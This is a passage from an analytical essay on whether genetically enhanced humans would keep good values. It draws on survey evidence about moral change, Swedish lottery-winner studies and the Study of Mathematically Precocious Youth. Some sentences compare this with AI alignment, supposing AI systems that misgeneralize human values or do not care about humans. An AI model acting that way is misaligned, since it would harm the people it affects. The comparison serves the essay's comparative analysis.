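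How well a varied group protects against bad values depends on how much harm one member can do alone. Suppose that each of ten enhanced people independently has a 10% chance of being a psychopath. The chance that psychopaths form a majority is only about 1 in 7,000, so they would almost never win a vote. But the chance that the group includes at least one is 65%. Even if the individual risk is 1%, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. A varied group therefore protects well against bad decisions that need wide support, but poorly against a disaster that one person can cause, such as releasing an engineered virus.

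The calculation also assumes that people's flaws are independent. Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members made the same mistakes and did less to check one another's flaws, while the public trusted them too much. If a popular set of edits slightly weakened sympathy, most members would have that flaw and might see the few without it as odd.

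Another commenter on KH's note expects a broad range of ability instead of a separate caste. Some parents would use the technology only to prevent disease, others to raise IQ a little, and a few to raise it as much as possible. Chance and upbringing would also spread out the results, since clinics could shift a child's traits but not control them precisely. With people at every level of ability, some would always be clever enough to understand those just above them. Benson-Tilsen makes a related argument for wide access, saying that societies usually rely on a strong moral majority to restrain people who behave badly. A few people can escape this restraint if only they have a powerful technology, but giving it to everyone strengthens the majority too.

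What the enhanced majority wants also matters for ordinary people. Carlsmith warns that a balance of power between many AI systems would not help humans if none of the systems cared about them, because humans might have nothing to bargain with. KH thinks ordinary people would be in a better position among enhanced humans. Enhanced people would need the same air and food, so they could not easily make the planet unlivable for others. They would also be expensive to raise, which should leave paid work for people of average ability. And a law that stopped swindlers from cheating an enhanced child's ordinary parents would protect other ordinary people too. These reasons are fairly strong while enhanced people have ordinary relatives and live among everyone else, but weaker once they can live apart.

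### Modest and vast enhancement

Some of the disagreement arises because people are imagining enhancements of very different sizes.

| Claim | Size of enhancement |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: augmented people pose no major alignment problem | One or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann |
| KH: modified people will still have pretty good values | "Somewhat modified", with no figure |
| Benson-Tilsen: society may be unable to teach or restrain enhanced people | About 30 to 50 IQ points |
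| Millidge: enhanced people would be harder to align than AI | IQs potentially in the 300s, with millions of such people born each year |

*FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* roughly defines an increase in intelligence as weak if it is below one standard deviation, medium if it is between 1 and 2.5, and strong if it is larger. By this standard, increases of 40 and 200 IQ points are both strong, although the second is far riskier if small changes in values add up.

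KH's argument is most convincing for weak and medium enhancement, where few steps have added up. Millidge's fears about people with IQs of 300 are not evidence against the argument at those levels, and a kind and sensible person with an IQ of 140 is little evidence about what would happen at 300. KH also expects no individual to become vastly more capable during biological enhancement, and so largely sets aside the case that troubles Millidge most.

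The level people reach matters as well as the size of the change. If editing raised a child's IQ from 100 to 150, she would reach a level found in about one person in 2,300, and schools, employers and courts have long experience of such people. If the same 50-point gain took a child from 150 to 200, nobody would have experience of anyone like her. The people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would be like the second child. They might differ only slightly from Einstein, which is a reason to expect recognizably human motives, but their parents and teachers would still be raising someone cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

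## By whose standard a changed value counts as a failure

Suppose that, ten years after her enhancement, Joan has given up nursing and works full-time to reduce the suffering of insects. She says she finally understands what compassion requires, but her sister says the Joan she loved is gone. They might agree on every fact about what Joan feels, believes and does, and still disagree about whether her values have failed.

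The four views don't share a standard for judging when a changed value is a failure. People who rely on innate drives, or on the similarity of human minds, hope that Joan's values will stay close to what they were, so a change this large looks like a failure to them. People who rely on reflection expect some large changes and hope they will be improvements. A pessimist could cite the insects as a clear case of misgeneralization, while an optimist about reflection could cite them as a success. More evidence about Joan won't settle the argument unless the two sides agree on what would count as a failure.

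### Three standards

By one possible standard, a change is a failure if Joan would not have endorsed it before her enhancement. The idea of value drift relies on this standard. But her endorsement could mean her immediate reaction, or what she would say after learning everything the later Joan knows and thinking it over. She might laugh at an insect charity today but support it if she learned that insects feel pain. The considered answer is fairer, since a person's values are what she would stand by after thought, but it is much harder to discover.

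Another possibility is to use the later person's standard. An addict who hates his addiction has failed by that standard, and so has a millionaire who wishes he still cared about his old friends. Anyone who is content with the change has not failed, however it happened, even if a brain injury destroyed the feeling that would have made him regret it.

The remaining standard is what is right, whatever either of them thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish views on which basic moral facts depend on people's attitudes from views on which they don't. If those facts depend on what people would accept after ideal reflection, the right answer for Joan may be the earlier Joan's considered answer.

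An edited embryo has no earlier self to consult, so the standard would have to come from the values of its parents or of society. Dale and Saad, writing about AI, suggest that the right standard may depend on who is affected. A personal assistant that affects only its owner can perhaps follow its owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims. Similarly, Joan's own opinion may be enough to judge a change in her taste in music, but not a change in how she would use power over everyone else.

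### The rejection of slavery

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained English slave ships in the early 1750s. He later said he had felt no scruples about the trade at the time. In 1788, by then a clergyman, he published a pamphlet against it in which he confessed his shame. The older Newton plainly thought he had improved, and nearly everyone today would agree. The young captain would probably have dismissed the pamphlet at first. But he was already a Christian who believed in treating others as he wished them to treat him, so he might have accepted its conclusion after thinking hard about it.

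Two imaginary contemporaries are harder to judge. A planter believes that some people are natural masters, and no fact or argument would change his mind. Then a fever leaves him unusually soft-hearted, and he frees everyone enslaved on his plantation. A London lawyer who detests slavery inherits an estate in Jamaica, and after ten comfortable years there he finds slavery perfectly natural.

| Change | Earlier person, after careful thought | Later person | What is right, if slavery is wrong |
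|---|---|---|---|
| Newton turns against the slave trade | Probably an improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| The planter frees the people he enslaved | Failure | Improvement | Improvement |
| The lawyer comes to accept slavery | Failure | Improvement | Failure |

The later person is satisfied in every case, so we can't distinguish Newton's case from the lawyer's by asking him. The earlier person would recognize the lawyer's decline, but would also count the planter's best act as a failure. The last column has the verdicts most people would want, but they rely on today's opinion of slavery. Many planters in 1750 would have filled in that column differently and with equal confidence.

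### Whether moral change is progress

Millidge's point that earlier societies would see today's values as a decline raises the same problem for whole societies. People today don't see it that way, but an AI system that had misgeneralized human values wouldn't have failed by its own standards either. One reply is that humanity has been moving towards its coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Millidge calls this claim unfalsifiable, because nobody can rerun history to see where else reflection might have led, and there is no objective standard for judging the result. He says the only way to avoid the problem is to assume that whatever future people come to value is correct, and that there would then be no reason to deny AI systems the same assumption.

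He is too quick to treat each past society as having one opinion. Enslaved people belonged to the societies that enslaved them, and few of them would have seen abolition as a regression. Some moral change is also easier to test than he allows. Defenders of slavery often said that Africans couldn't learn or govern themselves, which was false. Anyone who turned against slavery when they discovered this had improved by their own earlier standard, as had the surgeons who learned that newborns feel pain. But only some moral change is like this. A devout villager from 1650 might regard modern indifference to God as a catastrophe, and no experiment would show which of us is right.

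*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* answers Millidge by distinguishing how we should develop from how we are merely likely to develop. Even if our society would probably give way to something that fills the world with pointless molecular squiggles, that wouldn't mean we had really valued squiggles all along. But if people decided to make squiggles after reflecting carefully, understanding more and becoming better versions of themselves, KH thinks this might well be what should have happened. So KH can trust future people without assuming that whatever comes later is correct.

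It is hard to say what makes reflection careful, or a version of oneself better, without looking at the conclusion. If our only reason for not counting the lawyer's ten years in Jamaica as careful reflection is that he ended up accepting slavery, we have assumed the answer. The distinction needs a test that someone could apply without knowing whether slavery is wrong.

One test is whether a person would keep her new value after learning what caused it. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. The lawyer would have a similar reason for doubt if he learned that he had come to accept slavery because it paid for his house, but Newton would not have one if he learned that he had changed his mind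 by dwelling on what he had seen below deck.

The test can't be applied to all values at once. Some philosophers argue that natural selection shaped all human values without regard to moral truth, so none is justified. Dale and Saad point out that this argument would also undermine any value people used to choose a replacement. The test is therefore useful for judging particular changes against values that people still trust. Failing it shows only that a change lacks support, not that the change is bad, since the planter's fever fails too.

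Reversals are another clue, because if opinion moves one way and then back while the relevant facts stay the same, at least one of the moves was away from the right answer, whatever that is. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds such a pattern in the United States. Generations differ little, but opinion as a whole became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, and sharply more conservative around the turn of the century. It has since gradually become more liberal again, and in 2022 it was more favourable to legal abortion than in any earlier survey year. People on both sides of the abortion debate can agree that not all of these shifts were corrections.

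For enhanced people, a reasonable working standard is whether the earlier person would endorse the change after learning what the later person knows and how the change came about. Newton's change meets this standard, and the lawyer's doesn't. The standard gives the wrong answer about the planter, as it would for any enhanced person who started with terrible values, so the choice of whom to enhance matters even more.

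### Changing opinions of interracial marriage

In 1958, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). The Supreme Court legalized such marriages nationwide in 1967, but approval was still only 20% a year later. That year, 56% of non-white adults approved, compared with 17% of white adults, so what "society" thought depended heavily on whom one asked. Approval first reached a majority in 1997, at 64%, and rose to 94% by 2021.

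Gallup's figures by age make it possible to follow roughly the same people over time. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 49. By 2021 these two groups made up most of the over-50s, 91% of whom approved. If nobody had changed their mind, the figure would have been about 60%. Deaths and immigration make the comparison inexact, but it suggests that around three-quarters of those who hadn't approved in 1991 had changed their minds by 2021.

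In *Changing Hearts and Minds*, the data scientist Allen Downey finds the same pattern in the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972. Older people were more likely to want laws against interracial marriage, but within almost every generation, support for such laws fell as people aged. Some respondents may have kept their views and only learned not to share them with an interviewer. However, Downey points out in *You Would Choose Now* (2026) that rates of interracial marriage also rose.

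This is good evidence that adults can abandon a moral view they grew up with, but not that they reasoned their way out of it. Opinion on homosexuality shows how hard it is to tell why people changed their minds. The proportion of Americans who called same-sex relations wrong has fallen by about 46 percentage points since 1987. Downey estimates that changed minds alone would have produced a fall of 29 points, and the replacement of older generations a fall of 12. (The two don't add up to 46 because the model isn't linear in percentages.) He thinks advocacy is a plausible cause. From about 1990, more gay people came out to their families, and more gay characters appeared on television. A father who drops his objections after getting to know his son's boyfriend has learned something true, and would probably endorse the change even if he knew its cause. But television can also make things seem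 ordinary that people would be right to object to.

### Whether people revise their views or new generations replace them

Surveys that question different people each time can't show who changed their mind. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used a part of the General Social Survey that interviewed the same adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Suppose a woman says yes in the first interview and no in the second. If she has changed her mind, she will probably say no again in the third. If she has a settled opinion and one answer came from a slip or a passing mood, she is as likely to go back to yes as to say no again.

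Kiley and Vaisey turned this into an equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistently people answer. If φ is close to 1, changes in people's answers last. If φ is 0.5, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, so changes don't last. For most of the 183 questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

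One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given their new answer again in the third interview. The actual number was 147, which suggests that only about 18 people, or less than 1%, had changed their minds for good. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. On most questions, less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the share was never more than 5%.

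In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same questions with a different method, treating each of the three groups of respondents separately. Settled opinions explained the answers best in 71% of 536 cases and lasting revision in 16%, with the rest unclear. The only three questions that showed lasting revision in all three groups were about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar, not moral opinions.

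Small lasting changes add up, which could help reconcile these results with the history of interracial marriage. If 1% of people make a lasting change in the same direction every two years, 15% will have done so after 30 years. Gallup's figures shifted about twice as fast. Kiley and Vaisey's method would also miss a change that moved everyone equally. And they found lasting revision on all six questions about gay rights, which were in the news throughout the period. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels to challenge the claim that lasting change is rare after people's early years.

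The evidence weakens the claim that individuals correct themselves but does not refute it. Adults can revise a moral view, though usually slowly and often during a national debate about it. Otherwise, most seem to keep the opinions they had by early adulthood. This gives some support to the view that enhanced adults would keep their values, but less to the view that they would notice and fix their mistakes. Even the support for stable values is limited, because Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes can still change if circumstances do, and few changes of circumstance would be as large as an enhancement.

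Discussion may help people less on the topics where they need it most. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared answers to 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They also asked 802 people how hard others in their country would find each question to discuss. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest in most countries. Opinions on the harder topics had changed about as much as opinions on the easier ones, but slightly more of the change came from new generations replacing old ones. This could be because people hold such views more deeply, or because they rarely hear anyone challenge them.

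One generation replacing another is a poor substitute for people changing their own minds. A person who has held both views can compare them, so her preference for the new one is at least some evidence in its favour, while someone who grew up with the new view has never made the comparison. Over 90% of Americans born in the first two decades of the twentieth century thought homosexuality was wrong, and Downey finds that they died without changing their minds, so by their standard the country got worse.

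New generations don't always continue a trend. In the 2024 survey, Downey finds signs that the youngest Americans are more likely than the generations just before them to attribute racial inequality to inborn differences in ability. *New thinking about generational change about race* (2026) discusses a book by DeSante and Smith, who argue that younger generations are increasingly uncomfortable with racial discrimination but have not come to support policies that would reduce it.

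Downey (2026) suggests that in late adolescence and early adulthood, people may infer without much reflection that whatever is illegal is wrong, and keep that opinion for life. Those who grow up after a practice becomes legal then see less wrong with it. If this is correct, the morals of a generation of edited children would depend partly on laws that ordinary people had passed before anyone knew what the children would be able to do.

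## Whether sudden wealth changes what people value

Most adults seem to keep the moral opinions they had by early adulthood, but most also see no large change in their wealth. Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes can shift with circumstances, and testing this requires a large change in circumstances, such as a big lottery win. A win gives a person new options without altering her brain, so it isolates one of the four changes that enhancement could bring.

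Rich people do differ from others on average. In *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which Americans' choices affected the pay of workers who had done a real task. People in the top 5% for income and financial assets redistributed less to the low-paid worker than other Americans did. Money may have made them less egalitarian, but people who care little about equality may also try harder to get rich, and wealthy parents may pass on both their money and their opinions.

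A lottery can separate these explanations because chance decides who wins among people who buy the same number of tickets. If many winners later differ on average from similar players who won little or nothing, the money is almost certainly the reason. The players have to be similar because someone who buys 50 tickets a month is more likely to win than someone who buys one, and may also be a different sort of person.

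### From 22 winners to 400,000 players

The most famous study of winners made little use of this advantage. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 major winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events. However, a study of this size would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation nearly two times in three. The controls were not losing entrants in the same draws, so they may have differed from the winners all along. The study also measured happiness rather than values, and a winner who takes less pleasure in everyday events may care about her family as much as ever.

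Swedish records allow much better comparisons. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and their colleagues have data on more than 400,000 players who together won about a billion dollars. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, explain how they use it. Some winners of a scratch-card game called Triss go on television and scratch another ticket, which gives them anything from $7,000 to $700,000. Everyone on the programme has been lucky, and only chance determines how lucky. In a subscription lottery called Kombi, the researchers match each big winner with players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets that month and won nothing. They then estimate an equation:

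outcome = α × prize + group + earlier characteristics + error

A group is a set of players among whom chance alone decided the prizes, such as everyone who won the same type of Triss prize in the same year under the same rules. The number α is the average effect of each extra $100,000. The researchers checked the randomness and found that, among the people they later surveyed, age, education, earlier income and other characteristics did not predict prize size within groups.

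### A winner who works less

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that lottery winners earn modestly less from work after winning. The fall is immediate and lasting, and similar for men and women, young and old. A change in options alone could cause this fall, so it doesn't show that winners value work less.

Suppose Martin, a bus driver, has 50 hours a week to divide between driving and his allotment. He earns £20 an hour, so those hours are worth £1,000. He always spends a fifth of his total resources on free time, so he keeps 10 hours for the allotment and works 40. Then he wins a prize that pays £200 a week. His resources rise to £1,200, and a fifth of that is £240, which is worth 12 hours. He now works 38 hours a week, although he cares about free time exactly as much as before.

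Martin gives up £40 of earnings for each £200 of prize money, or 20p in the pound. For comparison, Cesarini and colleagues estimate that Swedes who receive a windfall at age 20 give up earnings equal to about 17% of it over the rest of their lives, while those who receive one at 60 give up 4%.

Now suppose winning had also changed Martin's values, so that he was willing to spend a quarter of his resources on free time. He would work 35 hours. An observer who knew only that his hours had fallen couldn't tell whether his values had changed, but could find out by waiting for the payments to stop. Martin would go back to 40 hours if only his options had changed, but if he had come to care more about his allotment, he would work 37.5 and accept the lower income.

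Investments can mislead an observer in the same way. *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, by Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, found that a $100,000 windfall reduces the share of a household's portfolio in risky assets by five percentage points. Such a fall can look like greater caution even when attitudes to risk haven't changed. Suppose a woman has £100,000 in savings, expects to earn another £900,000, and always wants 5% of the total in shares. She holds £50,000 of shares, half her savings. If she wins £100,000, she will want £55,000 of shares, little more than a quarter of her savings, which are now £200,000. The paper shows that winners' behaviour is consistent with unchanged attitudes to risk.

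Winners are also more satisfied with their lives. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that the increase in satisfaction lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Few winners seem to have gone badly wrong by their own later standards, though someone who had grown selfish and enjoyed it would also report being satisfied.

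Crime is a harder test because it doesn't depend on what winners say about themselves. Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, matched lottery players to criminal convictions in Sweden and to imprisonment in the United States. They found no significant effect in either country and could rule out effects much smaller than the usual difference in crime between rich and poor. Sudden wealth evidently doesn't make people much more or less likely to break the law, although these records don't cover the considerable harm a rich person can do legally.

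### Political and moral opinions

In 2016, Statistics Sweden sent a questionnaire to 4,820 players for the researchers, and 69% responded. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, in case reminding people of their luck affected their answers. The table gives the average effect of each extra $100,000 in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Opinion | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
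| Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.044 | 0.013 to 0.075 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.030 |
| Placing oneself on the political right | 0.022 | −0.007 to 0.051 |
| Belief that success comes from hard work | −0.028 | −0.063 to 0.007 |
| Self-serving moral views | 0.005 | −0.024 to 0.034 |
| Trust in other people | −0.008 | −0.039 to 0.023 |

The moral questions come closest to measuring values. Respondents judged how defensible it is to claim sickness benefit when healthy, dodge fares, evade tax, buy services on the black market, pay for sex, drive drunk or break the speed limit. Östling had earlier suggested that people who can suddenly afford more of something immoral will come to see less wrong with it, but on average the winners' views did not shift that way.

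There is one hint of a temporary effect. *The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports results separately for people who won before and after the start of 2005. The later winners leaned towards self-serving moral views, by 0.037 standard deviations per $100,000, while the earlier ones leaned slightly the other way. This difference was statistically significant, but so were three others of the 35 tested, and chance alone would produce about two, so it may well be a fluke. It is still worth checking in a larger sample, because the later winners probably had more of their money left.

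Winners clearly changed their minds about taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. Sweden abolished these taxes between 2005 and 2008, and the questionnaire asked about bringing them back. Under the old wealth tax, someone who had won $100,000 could have owed up to $803 a year. Winners' views on income taxes hardly changed. They had little at stake there, since they paid a few hundred dollars more tax on income from capital and about as much less on wages.

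Winners' opposition to these taxes also seemed to fade as they spent their money. The estimated effect immediately after a win is 0.108 standard deviations per $100,000, more than twice the average in the table. Ten years after a win, only about 20% of a typical prize still appeared in official wealth records. If the fading is real, these winners are like Martin if he went back to working 40 hours when his payments stopped. But each person answered questions only once, and the downward trend is not statistically significant.

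Winners' values may stay the same while their interests change. A woman with no savings who supports a wealth tax may care about fairness, or she may like taxes that other people pay. She has never had to choose between these, just as Joan had never had to decide exactly what she meant by relieving suffering. If she wins and turns against the tax, winning may have revealed what she valued all along. That isn't very comforting for anyone choosing people to enhance, because a selfish value that stays hidden until its owner becomes powerful does as much damage as a new one.

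Money by itself doesn't seem to explain why richer people in the survey were more opposed to redistribution. Among players who had won little, each extra $10,000 of annual household income was associated with 0.062 standard deviations more opposition. But a prize large enough to pay $10,000 a year for 20 years changed opposition by −0.002 standard deviations, effectively zero. The difference between rich and poor probably comes from something that preceded the money, such as upbringing or temperament.

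### Other studies of winners' politics

Few of the Swedish prizes were enormous. For *Personal Income and Attitudes Toward Redistribution* (2006), Doherty, Gerber and Green interviewed 342 American lottery winners. Of those who had bought their tickets alone, 83% had won more than $1 million. The largest prize was $15.1 million, paid over 20 years. People who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution, but their broader views on economic inequality and social insurance were much the same. These much larger prizes produced a pattern similar to the Swedish one, which is reassuring, though 342 people are too few to rule out moderate changes.

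Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2014) reported a much stronger shift to the right among British winners. Their data included 8,984 wins, but only 541 were of more than £500. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that these larger prizes averaged about £2,700. That would imply a shift of 1.5 standard deviations per $100,000, nearly 70 times the Swedish estimate. A few thousand pounds is unlikely to change anyone's politics that much, and the British sample was too small to detect an effect as small as the Swedish one, so chance probably exaggerated the result.

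Brännlund and colleagues found that Swedish winners were also no more likely than other players to vote or run for office, although turnout in Swedish national elections rises from about 65% among the poorest people to about 95% among the richest.

### Gifts and generosity

Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, studied an experiment in which a non-profit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payment was a big change for people on low incomes, and unlike lottery winners, they had not chosen to gamble. Their political preferences largely stayed the same.

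How people spend their money is a better, more direct measure of whether they care about others than their political opinions. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports on 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 to benefit other people, including almost $1,700 given to charity. The remaining $4,700 or so may include help for relatives and friends as well as strangers. According to Big Think, the researchers recruited participants through the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, and required them to spend everything within three months. TED's followers may be unusually idealistic, and people who have to spend $10,000 quickly may run out of things to buy for themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a windfall doesn't stop people from being generous, but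 it can't show whether the money made them care more or less than before.

*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* describes an experiment in which people promised a fraction of a possible lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people at each level. As the prize grew, people promised more euros but a smaller fraction. When the prize was €1,000, roughly a month's pay for people their age, they still promised about 20% of it. Giving away everything, the most common choice in earlier experiments with small sums, disappeared at high stakes.

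We can't conclude that €1,000 made these people less generous. Promising all of €5 means giving up a cup of coffee, while promising all of €1,000 means giving up the rent. Someone equally concerned for others and for herself in both cases can therefore give €5 in the first and €200 in the second. We also can't extend the trend to Joan's inheritance of two hundred million pounds. She would run out of personal uses for the money long before she had spent it, so the fraction she gave away might rise again, as it would if Carlsmith's hope about selfish desires is right.

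### What a lottery leaves out

Only eight respondents to the Swedish survey had won more than $1 million. Spread over 20 years, a $100,000 prize adds about $6,000 a year, which moves a household up less than 10 percentile points in the income distribution. A $400,000 prize is worth about as much as the difference in pay between a Swedish doctor and a Swedish nurse, and people don't expect nurses who retrain as doctors to lose their sense of right and wrong because of the higher pay.

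Lottery winners also stay in the same society, where the police still arrest them if they drive drunk and their relatives still complain if they forget a birthday. They gain hardly any power to coerce or harm people, so lottery studies can't provide the kind of evidence historians use to argue that political power corrupts. About half of the Swedish respondents were at least 51 when they won, whereas a genetically edited child would grow up with her advantages.

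Lottery players also choose to play, and the Swedish respondents differed modestly from other Swedes of their age and sex. They were less likely to have a degree or to be immigrants, and more likely to support left-wing parties, partly because the Social Democrats own the company that runs the Kombi lottery. People who never gamble might react differently to sudden wealth, but there is no sign of this in the American cash experiment.

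A more serious weakness is that an average can hide a few people who change a great deal. Suppose 5% of those who won $500,000 became much more self-serving, by two standard deviations, and nobody else changed. The average would move by 0.1 standard deviations. The Swedish estimate for a prize of that size is 0.025, with a range from about −0.12 to 0.17 that includes 0.1, so the survey could easily miss these people. Missing them wouldn't matter for most purposes, but if one enhanced person could cause a disaster alone, rare exceptions are the main danger.

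### What each view would have predicted

Pessimistic arguments differ in what they imply about lottery winners. Wei Dai's argument concerns situations unlike anything people have faced before. Buying a new kitchen with lottery winnings is not such a situation, so he could expect winners to behave normally. Millidge claims that wealth corrupts decent people. The Swedish results are evidence against a simple version of that claim, in which every increase in wealth does a little damage, but not against a version in which the damage begins only when a fortune is so large that other people can no longer constrain its owner.

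Lottery winners became no keener on redistribution. People who trust reflection might have expected a change, because winning half a million dollars on a scratch card shows that luck matters, and a thoughtful winner might conclude that the poor deserve more help. Winners did lean slightly towards believing that success depends on luck, though this could be chance. If they reflected on their good fortune, it seems to have had little effect on what they thought they owed to others.

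If innate drives keep values stable, winners' moral views should hardly change, because winning a lottery doesn't change the hypothalamus. The researchers found roughly this. However, Chen and Macosko's suggestion that dominance can alter the strength of drives would apply only to people who rise a long way in rank, and very few winners do. The view that similar minds keep similar values supports the same prediction even more strongly, since a winner has the same mind the day after the draw as the day before. The prediction could have failed only if money changed people very easily.

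## Whether much greater ability goes with different values

Profoundly gifted people have unusual minds but mostly live in ordinary circumstances, which makes them nearly the opposite of lottery winners. If great intelligence tended to change what people care about, their lives should show it. Psychologists have followed some of these people for decades.

### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

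The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. School tests couldn't distinguish a very bright twelve-year-old from an extraordinary one, because both got almost everything right. Lubinski and Benbow explain in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that Stanley offered the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children who had scored in about the top 3% on a school test, four or five years before they would normally take it. Few had studied algebra, so most had to work out much of the maths for themselves.

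| Group | People | Years recruited | How they qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | SAT score reached by 1 child in 100 |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | SAT score reached by 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | SAT score reached by 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–97 | Top 3% on a school test |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | Graduate students in leading science, maths and engineering departments |

Children qualified for the third group by scoring at least 700 out of 800 in maths or 630 in the verbal test. Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness* (2022) says participants have reported regularly on their lives and are now in their 50s and early 60s.

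Among these people, about 30% of those who scored 500 or more at 12 went on to earn doctorates, compared with 50% of those who scored 700 or more. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) found no threshold above which extra ability stopped mattering for achievement. So if values changed with ability as steadily as achievements do, SMPY would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

### Family and work at 50

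The first two groups answered a long survey in 2012 and 2013, when they were around 50. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports the results. The third group answered the same survey in 2017 and 2018. The survey included a question about what made their lives worth living.

| Ability at 12 or 13 | Men who mentioned family | Women who mentioned family | Men who mentioned work | Women who mentioned work |
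|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| 1 in 200 | 60% | 66% | 20% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68% | 75% | 18% | 25% |

The most able group mentioned both family and work somewhat more often than the least able, but every group mentioned family far more often than work. The comparison is imperfect because the third group was also born about a decade later than the first.

Men and women differed much as they do in the general population, so extraordinary ability doesn't seem to have erased those differences. Over the previous 15 years, men in the third group had averaged 48 hours a week on their careers and 34 on family and home, while women had averaged 44 and 41. Men cared more about high incomes, taking risks and making an impact, while women cared more about close relationships and part-time work, and felt more strongly that nobody should go without. The sexes did not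 differ significantly in how much they wanted to improve the human condition.

Men were also more inclined to think that society should invest in them because their ideas were better than most people's. Benson-Tilsen worries that enhanced people would think this way. But the survey compared equally gifted men and women, so it doesn't show that ability causes the belief.

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and a man who loves his children can still be ruthless towards everyone else. In the survey's one small test of behaviour, participants could keep a $20 gift card or donate the money to a scholarship fund for gifted children from poor families, and about 70% of the third group donated it. But the men's median income was $170,000, and the children who would benefit were much like the donors at that age. Without a comparison group of ordinary ability, we can't tell whether 70% is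 high.

### The same people at 13 and 33

SMPY also measured values directly, by giving participants a questionnaire called the Study of Values at around age 13. It makes people choose between six themes, so a higher score on one means a lower score on others.

| Theme | What high scorers care about | Boys who ranked it first | Girls who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Discovering the truth | 45% | 19% |
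| Political | Power and influence | 21% | 12% |
| Economic | Usefulness and wealth | 15% | 7% |
| Religious | Spiritual unity and meaning | 10% | 15% |
| Social | Love of other people | 8% | 29% |
| Aesthetic | Beauty and form | 7% | 22% |

(The columns add up to more than 100% because of ties.)

Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996), in *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, gave the questionnaire to 203 people from the top 1% at age 13 and again at 33. For each of the six themes, they checked whether the people who scored highest at 13 still scored highest at 33. These correlations averaged 0.37. They also checked whether each person's six themes had stayed in roughly the same order. The median correlation was 0.39 and the mean was lower, at 0.30, which suggests that some people's priorities had changed a great deal or even reversed.

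A correlation of 0.37 is modest. Suppose Daniel scores higher than 84% of his group on caring about other people at 13. On average, boys with his score will score higher than only about 64% of the group at 33. Some of the apparent change is measurement error, since people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently each time. If the scores had a reliability of 0.8 on each occasion, the true correlation would be about 0.46.

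The correlations within each person may make values look more stable than they were. Most boys ranked religion low at 13, and if most men in the group still did so at 33, almost any boy's profile would resemble almost any man's. A fairer test is whether a person's own strongest value lasts. Lubinski and his colleagues found that theoretical, economic and political values tended to go together among males, and aesthetic, social and religious values among females. A participant's strongest value at 13 was significantly more likely than chance to be either the strongest at 33 or closely related to the strongest at 33.

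No comparison group took the questionnaire, so the study can't show whether gifted people's values are more or less stable than anyone else's. *Stability and change in values* (Jin, 2010) combined many long-term studies and found that values become more stable with age, and that stability peaks late in early adulthood. Social values were among those that changed most over people's lives. The gifted teenagers' values may therefore have changed simply because they were teenagers.

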